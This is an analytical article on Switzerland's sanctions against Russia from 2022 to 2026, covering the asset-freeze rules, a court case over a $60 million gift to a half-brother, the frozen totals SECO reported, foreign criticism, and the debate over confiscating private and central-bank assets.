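The government met on Monday, 28 February, and its order took effect that evening, so nobody had an opportunity to object before the freeze. Two texts amended the 2014 ordinance that day. The Swiss Federal Council's *Verordnung über Massnahmen im Zusammenhang mit der Situation in der Ukraine* (2022), in its version of 28 February, changed the ordinance's title and provisions. The Swiss Federal Council's *Verordnung über Massnahmen zur Vermeidung der Umgehung internationaler Sanktionen* (2022) amended the annex that had listed the people with whom banks could not start new business. The government did not print that annex in the official compilation of laws. Freezes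 could be checked afterwards, and SECO's *Ukraine* (2022) notes that the total of frozen assets can fall when clarifications end a precautionary freeze. The Swiss Times' *Federal Council rejects fundamental adjustments to the sanctions regime* reports that the government later rejected calls for fundamental changes to the system, arguing in part that sanctioned people could already assert their rights.

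The government did not cite any treaty or contract as an obstacle to the freeze. The only agreement with Russia that it mentioned on 28 February was the visa agreement, which it partly suspended that day. A client's contract with his bank could not prevent the freeze either, since the bank had to obey the ordinance.

### A decision for each package

On 4 March 2022 the government announced that it would decide "autonomously" on any further EU sanctions. It has since decided on each package separately, but has adopted nearly all the measures. SECO described Swiss and EU sanctions as "identical" in 2025, according to *Over $8B of Russian central bank assets frozen in Switzerland* (2025).

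Switzerland did not adopt every EU measure. The clearest exception dates from 25 March 2022, when the government adopted the rest of the EU's fourth package but declined to ban broadcasts by the Russian state media outlets Sputnik and Russia Today. It accepted that Russia used them for propaganda and disinformation, but the Swiss Federal Council's *Ukraine* (2022), the release issued that day, argues that answering false and harmful statements with facts is more effective than preventing their broadcast. In April 2022 the government also postponed adopting an EU ban on awarding public contracts to Russians, because it was unclear how the ban would fit the division of powers between the federal government and the cantons. It adopted the ban in August.

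Neither exception helped anyone with a frozen account. When the government completed its adoption of the EU's 19th sanctions package in February 2026, it described its asset-freeze list of about 2,600 people and entities as identical to the EU's (Swiss Federal Council, *Ukraine*, 2026).

The lists diverged with the next package, the EU's 20th, which it adopted on 23 April 2026. EAER added 115 people and entities to the Swiss list on 22 May but left out seven companies in a third country for the time being. EAER's *Ukraine* (2026) attributes the omission to "operational measures" that already prevented circumvention, but does not explain what these were. The Federal Council adopted the remaining measures on 19 August. By then the freezes covered around 2,790 people and entities, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council implements 20th package of sanctions in line with previous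 practice* (2026).

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) suggests that the government may have used the phrase "in line with previous practice" to calm fears that it was about to depart from the EU's approach. The firm expects Switzerland to keep following the EU in substance, with its own exceptions and delays. In 2022 the Swiss freeze followed the EU's decisions within days, but people listed under the 20th package had about four weeks. In principle, that gave them time to move money out, though a careful bank might refuse a large transfer for a client the EU had just sanctioned.

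In August 2026, while the war was still going on, the government also removed a rule it had based on its duty of equal treatment as a neutral state. Schellenberg Wittmer's *Switzerland lifts sanctions on exports to Ukraine* (2026) reports that it lifted the sanctions-related restrictions on exporting arms, dual-use goods and other militarily useful goods to Ukraine. The restrictions on Russia remained.

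The government adopted measures from the EU's 21st package on 4 November 2026 and froze the assets of another 254 people and entities. This time it left two Russian citizens off the list, according to *Швейцарія синхронізувалася з 21-м пакетом санкцій Євросоюзу проти Росії* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site Європейська правда. The article gives neither their names nor a reason. It also reports that the tighter export controls do not apply to 14 companies in third countries for now. At the same time, the EAER removed six people and one company from the Swiss list because the EU had done so, according to UA.News' *Switzerland has joined the EU's new package of sanctions against Russia*. Switzerland can therefore choose not to sanction someone the EU has sanctioned, but depositors have no published criterion for judging whether it will exempt them.

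## What the Swiss freeze prohibits and how it can be challenged

Article 15 of the Ukraine Ordinance determines what a person on the Swiss list can still do with his property. The government has amended the article many times, mostly to add exceptions. In its version of 26 February 2026, the Swiss Federal Council's *Ordinance on measures related to the situation in Ukraine* (2022) freezes whatever the following own or control, directly or indirectly:

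1. people, companies and organisations named in Annex 8, the Swiss sanctions list;
2. anyone acting for them or on their instructions;
3. companies and organisations that they, or those acting for them, own or control.

Ownership is usually on record, but control is harder to establish because the ordinance does not define what it means to control another person's money.

Paragraph 2 also prohibits anyone from giving a listed person money or making any other property available to him, even indirectly. A custodian who hands an asset back to a listed depositor would breach both this paragraph and the freeze.

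Article 1 divides property into two classes. Assets are financial: cash, deposits, securities, debts, guarantees and crypto-assets. Economic resources are everything else, "whether tangible or intangible, movable or immovable". The original text of 4 March 2022, the Swiss Federal Council's *Massnahmen im Zusammenhang mit der Situation in der Ukraine* (2022), already had this wording, which is broad enough to cover a patent or a software licence. According to the Swiss Federal Council, the authorities had blocked houses, sports cars, works of art, furniture and musical instruments by the end of 2023.

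The freeze prohibits all dealings with financial assets except a bank's normal administration of them. It also stops owners from using economic resources to obtain money, goods or services, for example by selling, leasing or mortgaging them. A listed person can presumably still live in his frozen house but cannot rent it out.

### Reporting and exemptions

Article 15 applies as soon as a name appears in Annex 8, so a bank blocks the account without waiting for an order from SECO. Article 16 requires anyone who holds or manages property that the freeze may cover to report it to SECO without delay. When the list changed on 31 March 2026, VQF (2026), an industry body for Swiss financial intermediaries, passed on the instruction to block the assets and report the clients. The change took effect at 11 p.m. the next day.

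According to *Sanctions 2026*, a guide by lawyers at Baker McKenzie (Reich, Projer and colleagues, 2026), the Federal Administrative Court held in October 2025 that a bank which has blocked property on its own initiative needs only "a certain degree of plausibility" for its report. SECO must meet a higher standard to keep the property frozen. Some owners get their property back at this stage. In 2023, they recovered CHF 140 million from precautionary freezes after investigations found that the legal requirements were not met.

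Some exemptions apply without a permit. Debtors can pay a listed person what they owe, and banks can credit interest, as long as the money goes into a blocked account. Article 15(3bis) also allows any release or payment necessary to provide data-centre services in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

For most other purposes the owner needs permission from SECO, which may grant it "exceptionally". Article 15(5) covers existing contracts, arbitral awards and court decisions, humanitarian work, and the prevention of serious harm to health, safety or the environment. Article 15(5ter) adds cases of hardship and the interests of Switzerland. Other paragraphs apply only to particular banks and companies, identified by their numbers in the sanctions list. For example, SECO could let some of them wind up old business by a deadline or use frozen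 funds for trade in food and fertiliser.

Several of these exemptions help other people more than the owner. SECO can let creditors collect from a frozen account. It can release property to settle a price or compensation after the Russian state has forced a Swiss, EEA or British owner out of a company in Russia. It can also release property that a Swiss, EEA or British authority has lawfully taken in the public interest, if the compensation stays frozen. Under Article 15(5bis), listed owners had a limited time to sell their stakes in Swiss and EEA companies, and the proceeds stayed frozen. A depositor may therefore have different or fewer assets when a freeze ends, even if Switzerland has confiscated nothing.

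### Central bank reserves and large deposits

The immobilisation of the Russian central bank's reserves does not depend on Article 15. SECO's *CHF 7.4 billion of Russian central bank assets held in Switzerland* (2023) dates the immobilisation from 25 March 2022, three weeks after the government banned transactions with the bank.

For the first year, the government did not require holders to report these reserves. It introduced a reporting duty on 29 March 2023 and gave them until 12 April to comply. The duty applies to anyone who holds or controls the reserves or is a counterparty to them. Holders must now report every quarter and tell SECO at once about any extraordinary loss or damage.

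The limit on deposits also affects Russians who are not on a sanctions list. Swiss banks may not accept deposits from Russian nationals, or from people and companies in Russia, if the total exceeds CHF 100,000 per person. The limit does not apply to Swiss or EEA nationals, or to anyone with a temporary or permanent residence permit from Switzerland or an EEA state.

Owners could still use larger existing deposits. Banks only had to report them, in aggregated form, by 3 June 2022, and the Swiss Federal Council distinguishes this duty from the freeze. A Russian living in Moscow with CHF 5 million in Geneva could withdraw the money but could not pay it back in. This restriction applied because of his nationality and place of residence, regardless of his views on the war or his links to the Russian government.

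### Technology, software and services

The ordinance also restricts what Swiss suppliers can send to Russia. Article 4 prohibits the sale, delivery, export, transit and transport of dual-use goods (goods with both civil and military uses) to Russia or for use there. Article 5 applies the same ban to a longer list of goods that could strengthen Russia's armed forces, technology or defence industry. Paragraph 2 of each article prohibits related services of any kind, including technical advice, brokerage and financing.

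Separate paragraphs have covered intangible transfers since 16 August 2023. Articles 4(2bis) and 5(2bis) prohibit selling, licensing or otherwise transferring intellectual property and trade secrets connected with the controlled goods to anyone in Russia. They also prohibit granting rights to consult or reuse protected material. Giving an engineer in Russia remote access to a protected design would therefore be unlawful, just as posting the drawings would be. Article 9(5bis) contains the same rule for aerospace technology and Article 11(2bis) for the energy sector.

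Since May 2025, Article 11(1bis) has prohibited supplying certain energy-sector software to Russia or making it available there. The EU has a broader ban on business software and related services in Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014. *OA-Update 2026/04* (2026), a bulletin from the Ost-Ausschuss der Deutschen Wirtschaft for German companies trading with eastern Europe, reports that a German licence allowing some exceptions is due to expire on 31 March 2027 and that the EU sanctions will probably outlast it. Given Swiss practice so far, a Swiss software supplier should expect a similar rule.

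Under Article 6, SECO can authorise some civilian exceptions to Articles 4 and 5, including software updates, consumer communication devices, and cybersecurity for people and companies in Russia other than the government and the companies it controls. SECO must refuse if it has reason to believe that the goods or services are for a military user. In the version of 26 February 2026, these exceptions end on 28 February, so anyone relying on them would have to check for an extension. Under Article 8, the authorities must also suspend or revoke a permit if changed circumstances mean the conditions for granting it no longer hold.

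The rules restrict companies in other countries through contracts. Since December 2024, Article 14g has required a Swiss company that licenses technology connected with certain high-priority goods to include a contract term forbidding its partner to use the technology for goods destined for Russia. If SECO warns an exporter that a shipment to a third country may be meant for Russia, the exporter then needs a permit.

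In November 2025 the government opened a consultation on the *Bundesgesetz über die Wahrung der neutralitätsrechtlichen Verpflichtungen* (2025), a draft federal act on the parallel restrictions that neutrality required for exports to Ukraine. It lifted those restrictions in August 2026.

Articles 4 and 5 apply based on where the goods are going, whether or not the recipient is on the sanctions list. They contain no general exception for goods that already belong to the recipient. A custodian holding controlled technology could therefore be unable to return it to an unsanctioned owner in Russia.

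### A gift of $60 million

The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht)'s *Urteil vom 2. Februar 2026* (2026), in case B-3805/2025, shows how the freeze can reach the property of someone who is not on the list. The judgment does not name the two men involved, a Russian billionaire and his half-brother.

On 1 March 2022, the day after Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions, a billionaire signed a deed giving his half-brother $60 million. Their bank moved the money to the half-brother's account on 2 March, with the reference "Gift to Brother". The EU sanctioned the billionaire on 15 March and Switzerland did the same on 16 March, but neither measure named the half-brother. On 6 April the bank told the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) that it had blocked the $60 million.

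The half-brother asked SECO on 7 June 2022 to find that the freeze did not apply to his account. SECO refused on 28 April 2025, and he appealed to the court the following month.

The court had to decide whether the billionaire still controlled the money. It asked who actually had the final say over how the money was used, regardless of who legally owned it. It assessed this as of the date of SECO's decision, not the date of the gift.

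To apply the test, the court used guidance that SECO publishes for banks and businesses. It lists five criteria for transfers to third parties:

- how close the two people are;
- whether the recipient is financially and professionally independent;
- how the transfer compares in size and frequency with earlier ones;
- what any formal agreement between them provides;
- whether the terms are those that strangers would have agreed.

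SECO's *Auslegungshilfe Sanktionsmassnahmen* (2023), an earlier version of this guidance, states that it is not legally binding. The court accepted it as an aid to interpretation because it follows the European Commission's guidance and Switzerland wants to stay close to EU practice. EU officials therefore influence how Switzerland interprets control, as well as whom it lists. The chapter on freezes also applies to Switzerland's other sanctions ordinances, so depositors from the next sanctioned country can expect similar criteria.

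The half-brother had some good evidence. He was rich in his own right, and the deed described the gift as "without any restrictions and terms". The billionaire had no power of attorney over the half-brother's account and had given him $67 million once before, in 2017.

The court gave this evidence little weight. It regarded the earlier gift as a one-off that might have been made for tax reasons. It also considered that the billionaire must have expected sanctions by 28 February 2022 at the latest, because the EU had listed two of his long-standing business partners that day. People trying to evade a freeze typically write unconditional deeds, so the wording proved little. This is reasonable, but it is hard to see what wording would have helped an honest recipient.

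The other transfers were more damaging. Between 23 February and 14 March 2022 the billionaire gave three close relatives $280 million, including the $60 million. The court thought he must have expected sanctions by 28 February. He made the first payments, worth $90 million, on 23 February, the day before the invasion. But most of the money moved after 28 February, and the court saw a pattern of benefiting relatives shortly before a freeze.

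The half-brother said the war had wiped out much of the value of his shares, so he had needed cash to pay for a painting he had bought at auction in November 2021. The court did not believe him. He had turned down a bridging loan from the bank and bought several expensive watches later in 2022.

The court also considered an incident in Zurich on 13 October 2022, when an associate of the billionaire emptied a safe-deposit box held in another relative's name and withdrew money from that relative's account. The billionaire had powers of attorney over the box and the account, so the freeze applied to both, and the bank should have stopped the associate. The bank later told SECO that it had paid out the money by mistake. SECO does not know what was in the box.

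### The standard of proof and the right to property

SECO had to establish control by preponderant probability (*überwiegende Wahrscheinlichkeit*), not beyond doubt. Under this standard, the reasons for a conclusion must be so weighty that other explanations do not seriously come into consideration. Swiss courts use it in sanctions cases because much of the evidence is abroad. SECO bears the burden of proof, but once it has produced convincing indications, the owner has to cast serious doubt on them.

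SECO met this standard, and the court dismissed the appeal. The court found it preponderantly probable that the billionaire had placed the money with his half-brother to avoid a freeze while keeping control of it. Reich and colleagues summarise the judgment more cautiously, saying the court held that his continued control could not be excluded.

There is strong evidence that the billionaire meant to evade sanctions in March 2022, but weaker evidence that he still controlled the money in April 2025. The court held that SECO could infer his continued control from the original transfer as long as nothing suggested that the relationship had changed since, and it dismissed the possibility of a family quarrel as too vague. But the money had been frozen for three years, so the half-brother could not have shown his independence by spending it.

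He also argued that the freeze violated his constitutional right to property. The court replied that he was still formally the owner, that the Embargo Act provided a sufficient legal basis, and that Switzerland had a legitimate interest in not becoming a hub for sanctions evasion. He had offered to report monthly on how he used the money if SECO released it. The court rejected this offer because supervised use would defeat the purpose of a freeze. SECO allows comparable safeguards, known as ring-fencing, only for companies, so that a Swiss business can keep operating even though a sanctioned person owns or controls it.

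The half-brother had to pay CHF 50,000 in costs. He had 30 days to appeal to the Federal Supreme Court.

### Getting off the list

A listed person, by contrast, has to get his name removed from Annex 8. Under Article 16 of the Embargo Act, the economics department (EAER) decides who is on that list, without a vote of the full government. The department issued one change, signed by Guy Parmelin, on 18 February 2025, and it took effect the next day (Eidgenössisches Departement für Wirtschaft, Bildung und Forschung, 2025).

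Swiss courts can review sanctions even though they are part of foreign policy. The Federal Administrative Court can examine whether the authorities established the facts correctly, gave the person a fair hearing and kept within the law, including the constitutional requirement of proportionality. In 2013, the Federal Supreme Court applied the same standard of proof to delisting requests. But judges hesitate to question the government's judgement on whether a measure is needed when it protects Swiss interests and has major political effects. They are therefore unlikely to delist someone whom the EU still considers a supporter of the war.

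A Swiss judgment also has no effect on the EU's list. A person who won in Switzerland would still have his accounts frozen in Frankfurt and Paris, and many Swiss banks would probably remain wary of him. Winning in the EU is more useful, because Switzerland usually copies removals from the EU's list. In 2023, it did so and reduced the frozen total by CHF 150 million.

Challenges can take years. The half-brother waited two years and ten months for SECO's 13-page decision. SECO admitted that it had lacked the staff to keep up with its Russia sanctions work since the end of 2022, but said it had also had to investigate payments to several relatives. The court said the delay was at the upper limit of what was acceptable, but did not find it unlawful, because SECO had been in regular contact with him since early 2024. The court itself took just over eight months to rule, by which time the bank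 had been holding the money for almost four years.

Other cases have varied in length, which can be roughly estimated because Swiss case numbers include the year of filing. The court decided B-547/2023, which it cites on the meaning of control, in November 2023, so that case took less than eleven months. B-4169/2023, on the standard of proof for banks' reports, took at least 21 months. These figures exclude the time the owners had already spent waiting for SECO.

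## The sums reported and the pressure to seize them, 2022–2026

SECO will not say whose assets Switzerland has frozen. Outsiders know about the freeze from a few court judgments and from the total value of the frozen assets, which SECO has announced at irregular intervals since March 2022. That total has ranged from CHF 5.75 billion to CHF 8.5 billion. Foreign politicians use it to judge how hard Switzerland is trying. SECO has warned that the total is a poor measure of effort, and some of its largest changes had nothing to do with enforcement.

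### The frozen total

The table gives all amounts in billions of Swiss francs, with the central bank's immobilised reserves in their own column.

| Date of the figure | Frozen assets | Central bank assets | Reasons for the change in frozen assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March 2022 | 5.75 | – | First figure |
| 7 April 2022 | 7.5 | – | More reports from banks |
| 12 May 2022 | 6.3 | – | 3.4 released, 2.2 found |
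| July 2022 | 6.7 | – | No breakdown |
| 25 November 2022 | 7.5 | – | No breakdown; longer sanctions list |
| May 2023 | – | 7.4 | – |
| 31 December 2023 | 5.8 | 7.24 | Securities lost value |
| 31 March 2025 | 7.4 | 7.45 | More assets found |
| 1 June 2026 | 8.5 | 6.8 | More assets found; gold rose |
| 24 November 2026 | 8.5 | 6.8 | June figures repeated |

SECO itself announced the figures from November 2022 to March 2025, and news agencies reported the earlier ones from its officials. The evidence for 2026 is less direct. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg quotes a SECO spokesman on the June figures. SECO's head of sanctions gave the November figures in a talk in Geneva. Bloomberg reported them, and the Azerbaijani news agency Report relayed Bloomberg's story in *Switzerland's frozen Russian asset haul climbs above $10B* (2026). He probably had no new count, since both totals match June's,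 although Switzerland had extended its sanctions list on 4 November.

### Too much frozen in spring 2022

Erwin Bollinger, a senior SECO official, gave the first total, more than $6 billion, less than four weeks after the freeze began. He called it a snapshot and expected it to rise, according to *Swiss freeze more than $6 billion worth of sanctioned Russian assets*, a Reuters story in the Oman Observer. Two weeks later the total was CHF 7.5 billion, and just under 900 people were on the sanctions list. Al Arabiya's *Switzerland has frozen $8 billion in assets under Russia sanctions* (2022) quotes him warning that banks were freezing some funds provisionally because it was often hard to establish who controlled them. "The tendency is to block more than would be necessary," he said.

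He was right. By 12 May the total had fallen, and Swissinfo reports the two flows behind the fall. Banks had released CHF 3.4 billion that they had frozen too quickly, and had found another CHF 2.2 billion:

7.5 + 2.2 − 3.4 = 6.3

The releases equalled 45 per cent of the April total. These owners waited at most eleven weeks, whereas the half-brother in the Federal Administrative Court's case was still waiting after almost four years. A depositor whom a bank mistakes for a sanctioned person, or links to one on weak evidence, can therefore expect to lose access to his account at once. He may regain access fairly soon, but his prospects are much worse if SECO agrees with the bank.

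Swissinfo's *Swiss note another slight rise in frozen Russian funds* gives the July total as CHF 6.7 billion. TASS, the Russian state news agency, gives the same number but mistakenly in dollars. By 25 November the total was back at CHF 7.5 billion, and the list had grown to 1,239 individuals and 116 businesses. The November total covers different assets from the April one, because much of the April money had gone back to its owners. Bollinger's early totals also included some houses, while the November figure covered only financial assets and SECO listed 15 properties separately.

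### The losses of 2023

Banks update their figures for SECO once a year, so SECO has to estimate between updates. On 1 December 2023 it put the total of frozen Russian assets at CHF 7.7 billion. Euromaidan Press' *Reuters* (2023) attributes the increase to the 300 people and 100 companies that Switzerland had added to its list that year. A fuller summary of the same story, UNIAN's *Швейцарія заморозила російські активи на $8,8 мільярдів*, adds that the estimate was preliminary and included probable gains on deposits, bonds and shares, as well as real estate and luxury cars.

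The banks' own data, which SECO published in April 2024, gave CHF 5.8 billion for the end of 2023. Part of the difference may come from the houses and cars, but mostly SECO had expected gains where there were heavy losses. The Swiss Federal Council put the net fall since December 2022 at CHF 1.7 billion and listed most of what lay behind it. In billions of francs:

- 7.50 at the start
- plus 0.58 in new freezes
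- plus 0.28 in gains on assets already frozen
- plus 0.05 from new names on the list
- minus 0.14 in precautionary freezes that SECO lifted
- minus 0.15 from names removed from the list

That comes to CHF 8.12 billion. The banks reported only CHF 5.8 billion, so falling prices must have reduced the total by about CHF 2.3 billion. Counting only the new freezes gives almost the same result (7.5 + 0.58 − 5.8 = 2.28) because the other four items nearly cancel out. The published totals are rounded, so the true loss could be CHF 0.1 billion higher or lower.

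The owners thus lost about 31 per cent of the opening total to falling prices in roughly a year, and recovered only 4 per cent of it through releases and delistings. The government says international sanctions reduced the value of securities connected with Russia. The banks had kept the securities safe, as they had promised, but this did not protect the owners from the loss in value. An owner with free access to his account could have sold some of them as prices fell.

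### Growth since 2024

The total then rose by CHF 1.6 billion to CHF 7.4 billion on 31 March 2025. SECO attributed the rise to further funds it had found and blocked, according to 24 Chasa's *Швейцария увеличи замразените руски активи в страната до 8,4 млрд. долара*, citing the German agency dpa. The number of frozen properties fell from 17 to 14 because some owners had come off the sanctions list and there was no legal basis for continuing other freezes. The list had grown to 1,859 people and 541 companies, as Swissinfo's *Der Wert der gesperrten russischen Vermögen hat zugenommen* reports.

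Between March 2025 and June 2026 the total rose by another CHF 1.1 billion. In Kommersant's *Объем замороженных в Швейцарии российских активов превысил $10 млрд*, SECO's head of sanctions attributes the rise to longer sanctions lists and the higher value of assets already frozen, especially gold. He did not say how much each contributed, so nobody outside SECO can produce a reconciliation like the one for 2023. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *В Швейцарии признали отсутствие юридических основания для конфискации активов РФ* dates the 2026 total to 1 July, but the spokesman, quoted directly in Fakti.bg, says 1 June.

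The Russian central bank's assets, by contrast, fell by 9 per cent to CHF 6.8 billion. Switzerland had unblocked none of them, but they are held in a basket of currencies that lost value against the franc. This explanation is plausible, because the dollar amounts that news outlets printed beside the franc totals imply that the dollar lost about 7 per cent against the franc between April 2025 and August 2026. The ban on transactions prevents the central bank from limiting such losses by moving its money into a stronger currency.

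### Why the frozen sum is not a share of Russian wealth

People often compare the CHF 7.5 billion that Switzerland froze with two much larger figures, but the three measure different things. Banks and other institutions reported CHF 46.1 billion in Russian deposits to SECO in 2022, and the Swiss Bankers Association estimated in March 2022 that Swiss banks held CHF 150–200 billion of Russian wealth. The frozen total equals 16 per cent of the first figure and 4 to 5 per cent of the second, but these percentages do not show that Switzerland let the rest escape sanctions.

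The frozen total covers all financial assets belonging to people on the sanctions list, whatever their nationality. The CHF 46.1 billion covers Russian deposits above the CHF 100,000 limit, whether or not their owners are on the list, but excludes deposits held by Russians exempt from that limit, such as those with a Swiss residence permit. The 123 institutions and people who reported these deposits held them in 7,548 client relationships, with an average of about CHF 6 million in each.

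The frozen total and the reported deposits may overlap very little, as three hypothetical clients show. A listed oligarch with a Swiss residence permit adds only to the frozen total. A listed oligarch in Moscow whose Geneva account holds only shares also adds only to the frozen total, since shares are not deposits. An unlisted dentist in Moscow with half a million francs on deposit in Zurich adds only to the reported deposits.

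The bankers' figure is even less precise. According to Swissinfo, SECO described it in April 2023 as an unofficial and "(very rough)" estimate of all the Russian assets that Swiss banks manage. It does not distinguish between listed and unlisted owners, and it dates from the first weeks of the war. Bloomberg's *Swiss Frozen Russian Asset Tally Jumps to $8.4 Billion* (2025) notes that nobody knows how the total has changed since. No one knows how much wealth listed people have in Switzerland, including what they hold through relatives and companies, which is the figure needed to settle whether the country has frozen enough.

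### Foreign criticism and the Swiss reply

In March 2022, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, pressed Switzerland to find and freeze assets faster. Critics thought SECO had too few staff, and cantonal officials complained of unclear instructions. Bollinger conceded there was room for improvement but said SECO could not "just go on a fishing expedition" through other departments' files. In April the American ambassador, Scott Miller, warned Swiss banks of negative consequences if they did not help search for oligarchs' money.

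The harshest attack came from the Helsinki Commission (2022), a US government body that monitors security and human rights in Europe and is made up mainly of members of Congress. Announcing a briefing for 5 May, it called Switzerland "a leading enabler of Russian dictator Vladimir Putin and his cronies" and accused the Russian elite of hiding stolen money behind Swiss secrecy laws.

Mark Pieth, a Swiss anti-corruption expert, argued at the briefing that Swiss rules against money laundering apply to lawyers who handle clients' money, but not to lawyers who only set up the shell companies and offshore accounts through which others move it (Swissinfo, *US commission accuses Switzerland of hiding Russian assets*). In March 2021, the Swiss parliament had refused to close this gap. A bank that sees only a shell company may never discover that a sanctioned person is behind it. Pieth suggested that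 the United States put such lawyers on its own sanctions list or deny them visas.

The Swiss government reacted sharply. Cassis called the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, to object, and a government spokesman said Switzerland had no reason to be ashamed of its record. Miller then told the newspaper *Le Temps* that the commission did not represent the Biden administration and that Washington was very pleased with Swiss efforts.

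By March 2023 the US ambassador was less pleased. Swissinfo's *US ambassador laments slow progress on freezing Russian assets in Switzerland* summarises an interview in which he said that Switzerland could block another CHF 50–100 billion. On 5 April the G7 ambassadors in Bern sent the government a letter, which Swissinfo describes from leaked copies. They wrote that independent sources put Russian holdings in Switzerland much higher than the frozen CHF 7.5 billion, and complained that lawyers' confidentiality could conceal the real owners. They wanted Switzerland to join the Russian Elites, Proxies, and Oligarchs (REPO) task force, through which Western states coordinate the search for sanctioned assets.

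SECO replied that cooperation already worked well and that Switzerland had no need to join for now. Its director, Helene Budliger Artieda, said no country, including the United States, had supplied detailed information that would justify freezing the sums Miller had mentioned. Swissinfo's *Switzerland and frozen Russian assets* reports that the National Council also voted against joining in April 2024.

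SECO also pointed out that Switzerland alone had frozen about a third as much as the whole EU, which had reported €21.5 billion. The REPO Task Force (2023) put its members' combined total at more than $58 billion in March 2023, about seven times the Swiss sum. Switzerland is the world's largest centre for managing foreigners' wealth, so one would expect its share of the frozen assets to be large for a country of its size. The Swiss total later fell to CHF 5.8 billion, or 28 per cent of the EU's figure.

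Miller's estimate is harder to defend. Even CHF 50 billion is more than all the large Russian deposits reported in 2022, including those of people who were not under sanctions. Wealth in securities could make up the difference, but Switzerland could freeze that much only if the sanctions list were far longer or listed people had hidden most of their assets. Miller offered no public evidence for either.

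Pieth and the ambassadors had a better point about hidden ownership, and SECO's figures for 2023 support it. New names on the list added only CHF 50 million to the frozen total that year, while SECO's investigations and the banks' clarifications added CHF 580 million. Most of the newly frozen money therefore seems to have belonged to people already on the list, whose assets the banks had missed or been unable to link to them. Critics were right that the first freeze was incomplete, though the known omissions come to a few billion francs at most.

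SECO had received more than 600 reports of suspected sanctions evasion by April 2025 and more than 870 by November 2026. By April 2025 it had also opened 68 penalty proceedings, 24 of which ended in final convictions. The Helsinki Commission returned to the subject at a later hearing, and its *Russia's Alpine Assets* describes Switzerland as "a weak link in Western sanctions enforcement".

The critics wanted Switzerland to freeze more Russian assets, and some also wanted the assets confiscated. Miller said in March 2023 that allies should, if necessary, confiscate them and use them to rebuild Ukraine. The Swiss government conceded much less on confiscation than it had on the freeze.

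### Private assets and the constitution

Ukraine raised the matter at a reconstruction conference in Lugano in July 2022, where its prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, argued that the aggressor should pay. Cassis replied that property was a fundamental right and that violating it would set a dangerous precedent. His ministry later said that the Embargo Act did not provide for confiscation and that parliament would have to change the law, as Sözcü's *İsviçre’den Ukrayna açıklaması* reports.

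Cassis left open the possibility of confiscating frozen Russian assets. He told the *Tages-Anzeiger* that governments had to think about how to finance reconstruction, and that any confiscation "must be done correctly under the rule of law". Ukrinform's *Switzerland supports seizing Russian frozen assets for Ukraine, while banks oppose idea* makes him sound like an advocate of confiscation, which goes further than his quoted remarks.

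At the government's request, a working group under the Federal Office of Justice concluded that Switzerland may not expropriate private assets of lawful origin without compensation. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council has received legal clarifications on frozen Russian assets* (2023), expropriating the frozen private assets in this way would be inconsistent with the constitution and violate Switzerland's international commitments. The government took note of these conclusions on 15 February 2023.

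The words "of lawful origin" leave room to confiscate assets of unlawful origin. That month, in another case, Switzerland began proceedings to confiscate more than CHF 130 million from associates of Viktor Yanukovych, the Ukrainian president who fell from power in 2014. The Swiss Federal Council's *Over CHF 130 million from entourage of former Ukrainian President Yanukovych targeted* states that the case was unrelated to the sanctions on Russia. Ukraine had opened criminal proceedings over the money and asked Switzerland for legal assistance, whereas the sanctions serve only to put political pressure on Russia.

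The same route is open in principle against an oligarch who stole his fortune, but it depends on evidence of a crime, usually from the country where it took place, and Russia is unlikely to help prosecute businessmen close to its government. EU law might eventually offer another way. In December 2023 the Swiss government was waiting for the final texts of two EU directives, one on penalties for breaking sanctions and one on recovering and confiscating assets, before deciding whether to adopt similar rules (SECO, *Russian assets*, 2023). Such rules could expose the property of people who evade sanctions to confiscation, but not that of an owner who had left his money where it was.

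### The central bank's money

The working group's finding did not settle what Switzerland could do with Russian state assets, which are protected differently. In an internal analysis that *SonntagsBlick* obtained and finews.asia summarised, Budliger Artieda wrote that the Russian central bank's balances in Switzerland are covered by immunity from enforcement, which shields state property from seizure abroad. She thought it unclear whether confiscating the balances could be compatible with international law.

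She also argued that sanctions are temporary and meant to change behaviour, and that someone whose property has already been confiscated has no reason to change his behaviour to get it back. This argument applies to private owners too. It is a sound objection to confiscating assets early in a war, but it is weaker if an owner no longer expects to get anything back or has no influence over his government, as must be true of many people on the list.

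The Swiss parliament has been more willing than the government to consider using Russian state assets. By March 2024 both chambers had instructed the government to work towards an international legal basis for using them to pay for Ukraine's reconstruction. The instruction did not authorise confiscation, and legal experts told Swissinfo that any change in Swiss law could face a popular vote. Switzerland had followed the EU closely on whom to sanction, but SECO's then head of sanctions, Simon Plüss, said in April that it would not simply adopt an EU decision on confiscation.

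Little of the money at stake is in Switzerland. SIF, the finance ministry's office for international finance, estimated in an early guide to the sanctions that Swiss banks held less than 2 per cent of the Russian central bank's money and the Swiss National Bank held none. Of the roughly €260 billion immobilised worldwide in early 2024, about €190 billion was at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium.

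### Why Switzerland had no windfall to give away

The EU has used income from the frozen Russian assets without confiscating the assets themselves. When bonds that the Russian central bank holds through Euroclear mature, the sanctions prevent Euroclear from paying out the proceeds. Euroclear invests the accumulated cash, and the income does not go to Russia. In 2023 Belgium promised Ukraine €1.7 billion from taxes on such income, and in July 2024 the EU released €1.5 billion of the profits themselves.

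Switzerland did not follow. SECO stated that the Russian central bank's funds in Switzerland produced no "extraordinary income", according to Swissinfo. SECO's spokesman said in Swissinfo's *What's behind Switzerland's caution over unfreezing Russian assets to aid Ukraine?* that this was because the Swiss securities depository holds nothing for the Russian central bank, whose money is in liquid form at commercial banks.

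This explains why no Swiss institution has made profits on Euroclear's scale, but not what happens to the ordinary interest. Banks usually earn something on client deposits, and SECO's statements do not make clear how much they earn on these or whether they credit any of it to the central bank's blocked accounts. At an assumed 3 per cent a year, CHF 7.4 billion would yield about CHF 220 million, a modest sum. According to Swissinfo's *Frozen Russian assets are not very profitable, say Swiss authorities*, SECO claimed only that the freeze did not lead to "substantial profits". Switzerland could therefore avoid a difficult decision about the yields partly because they were so small.

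### SECO's position in 2025 and 2026

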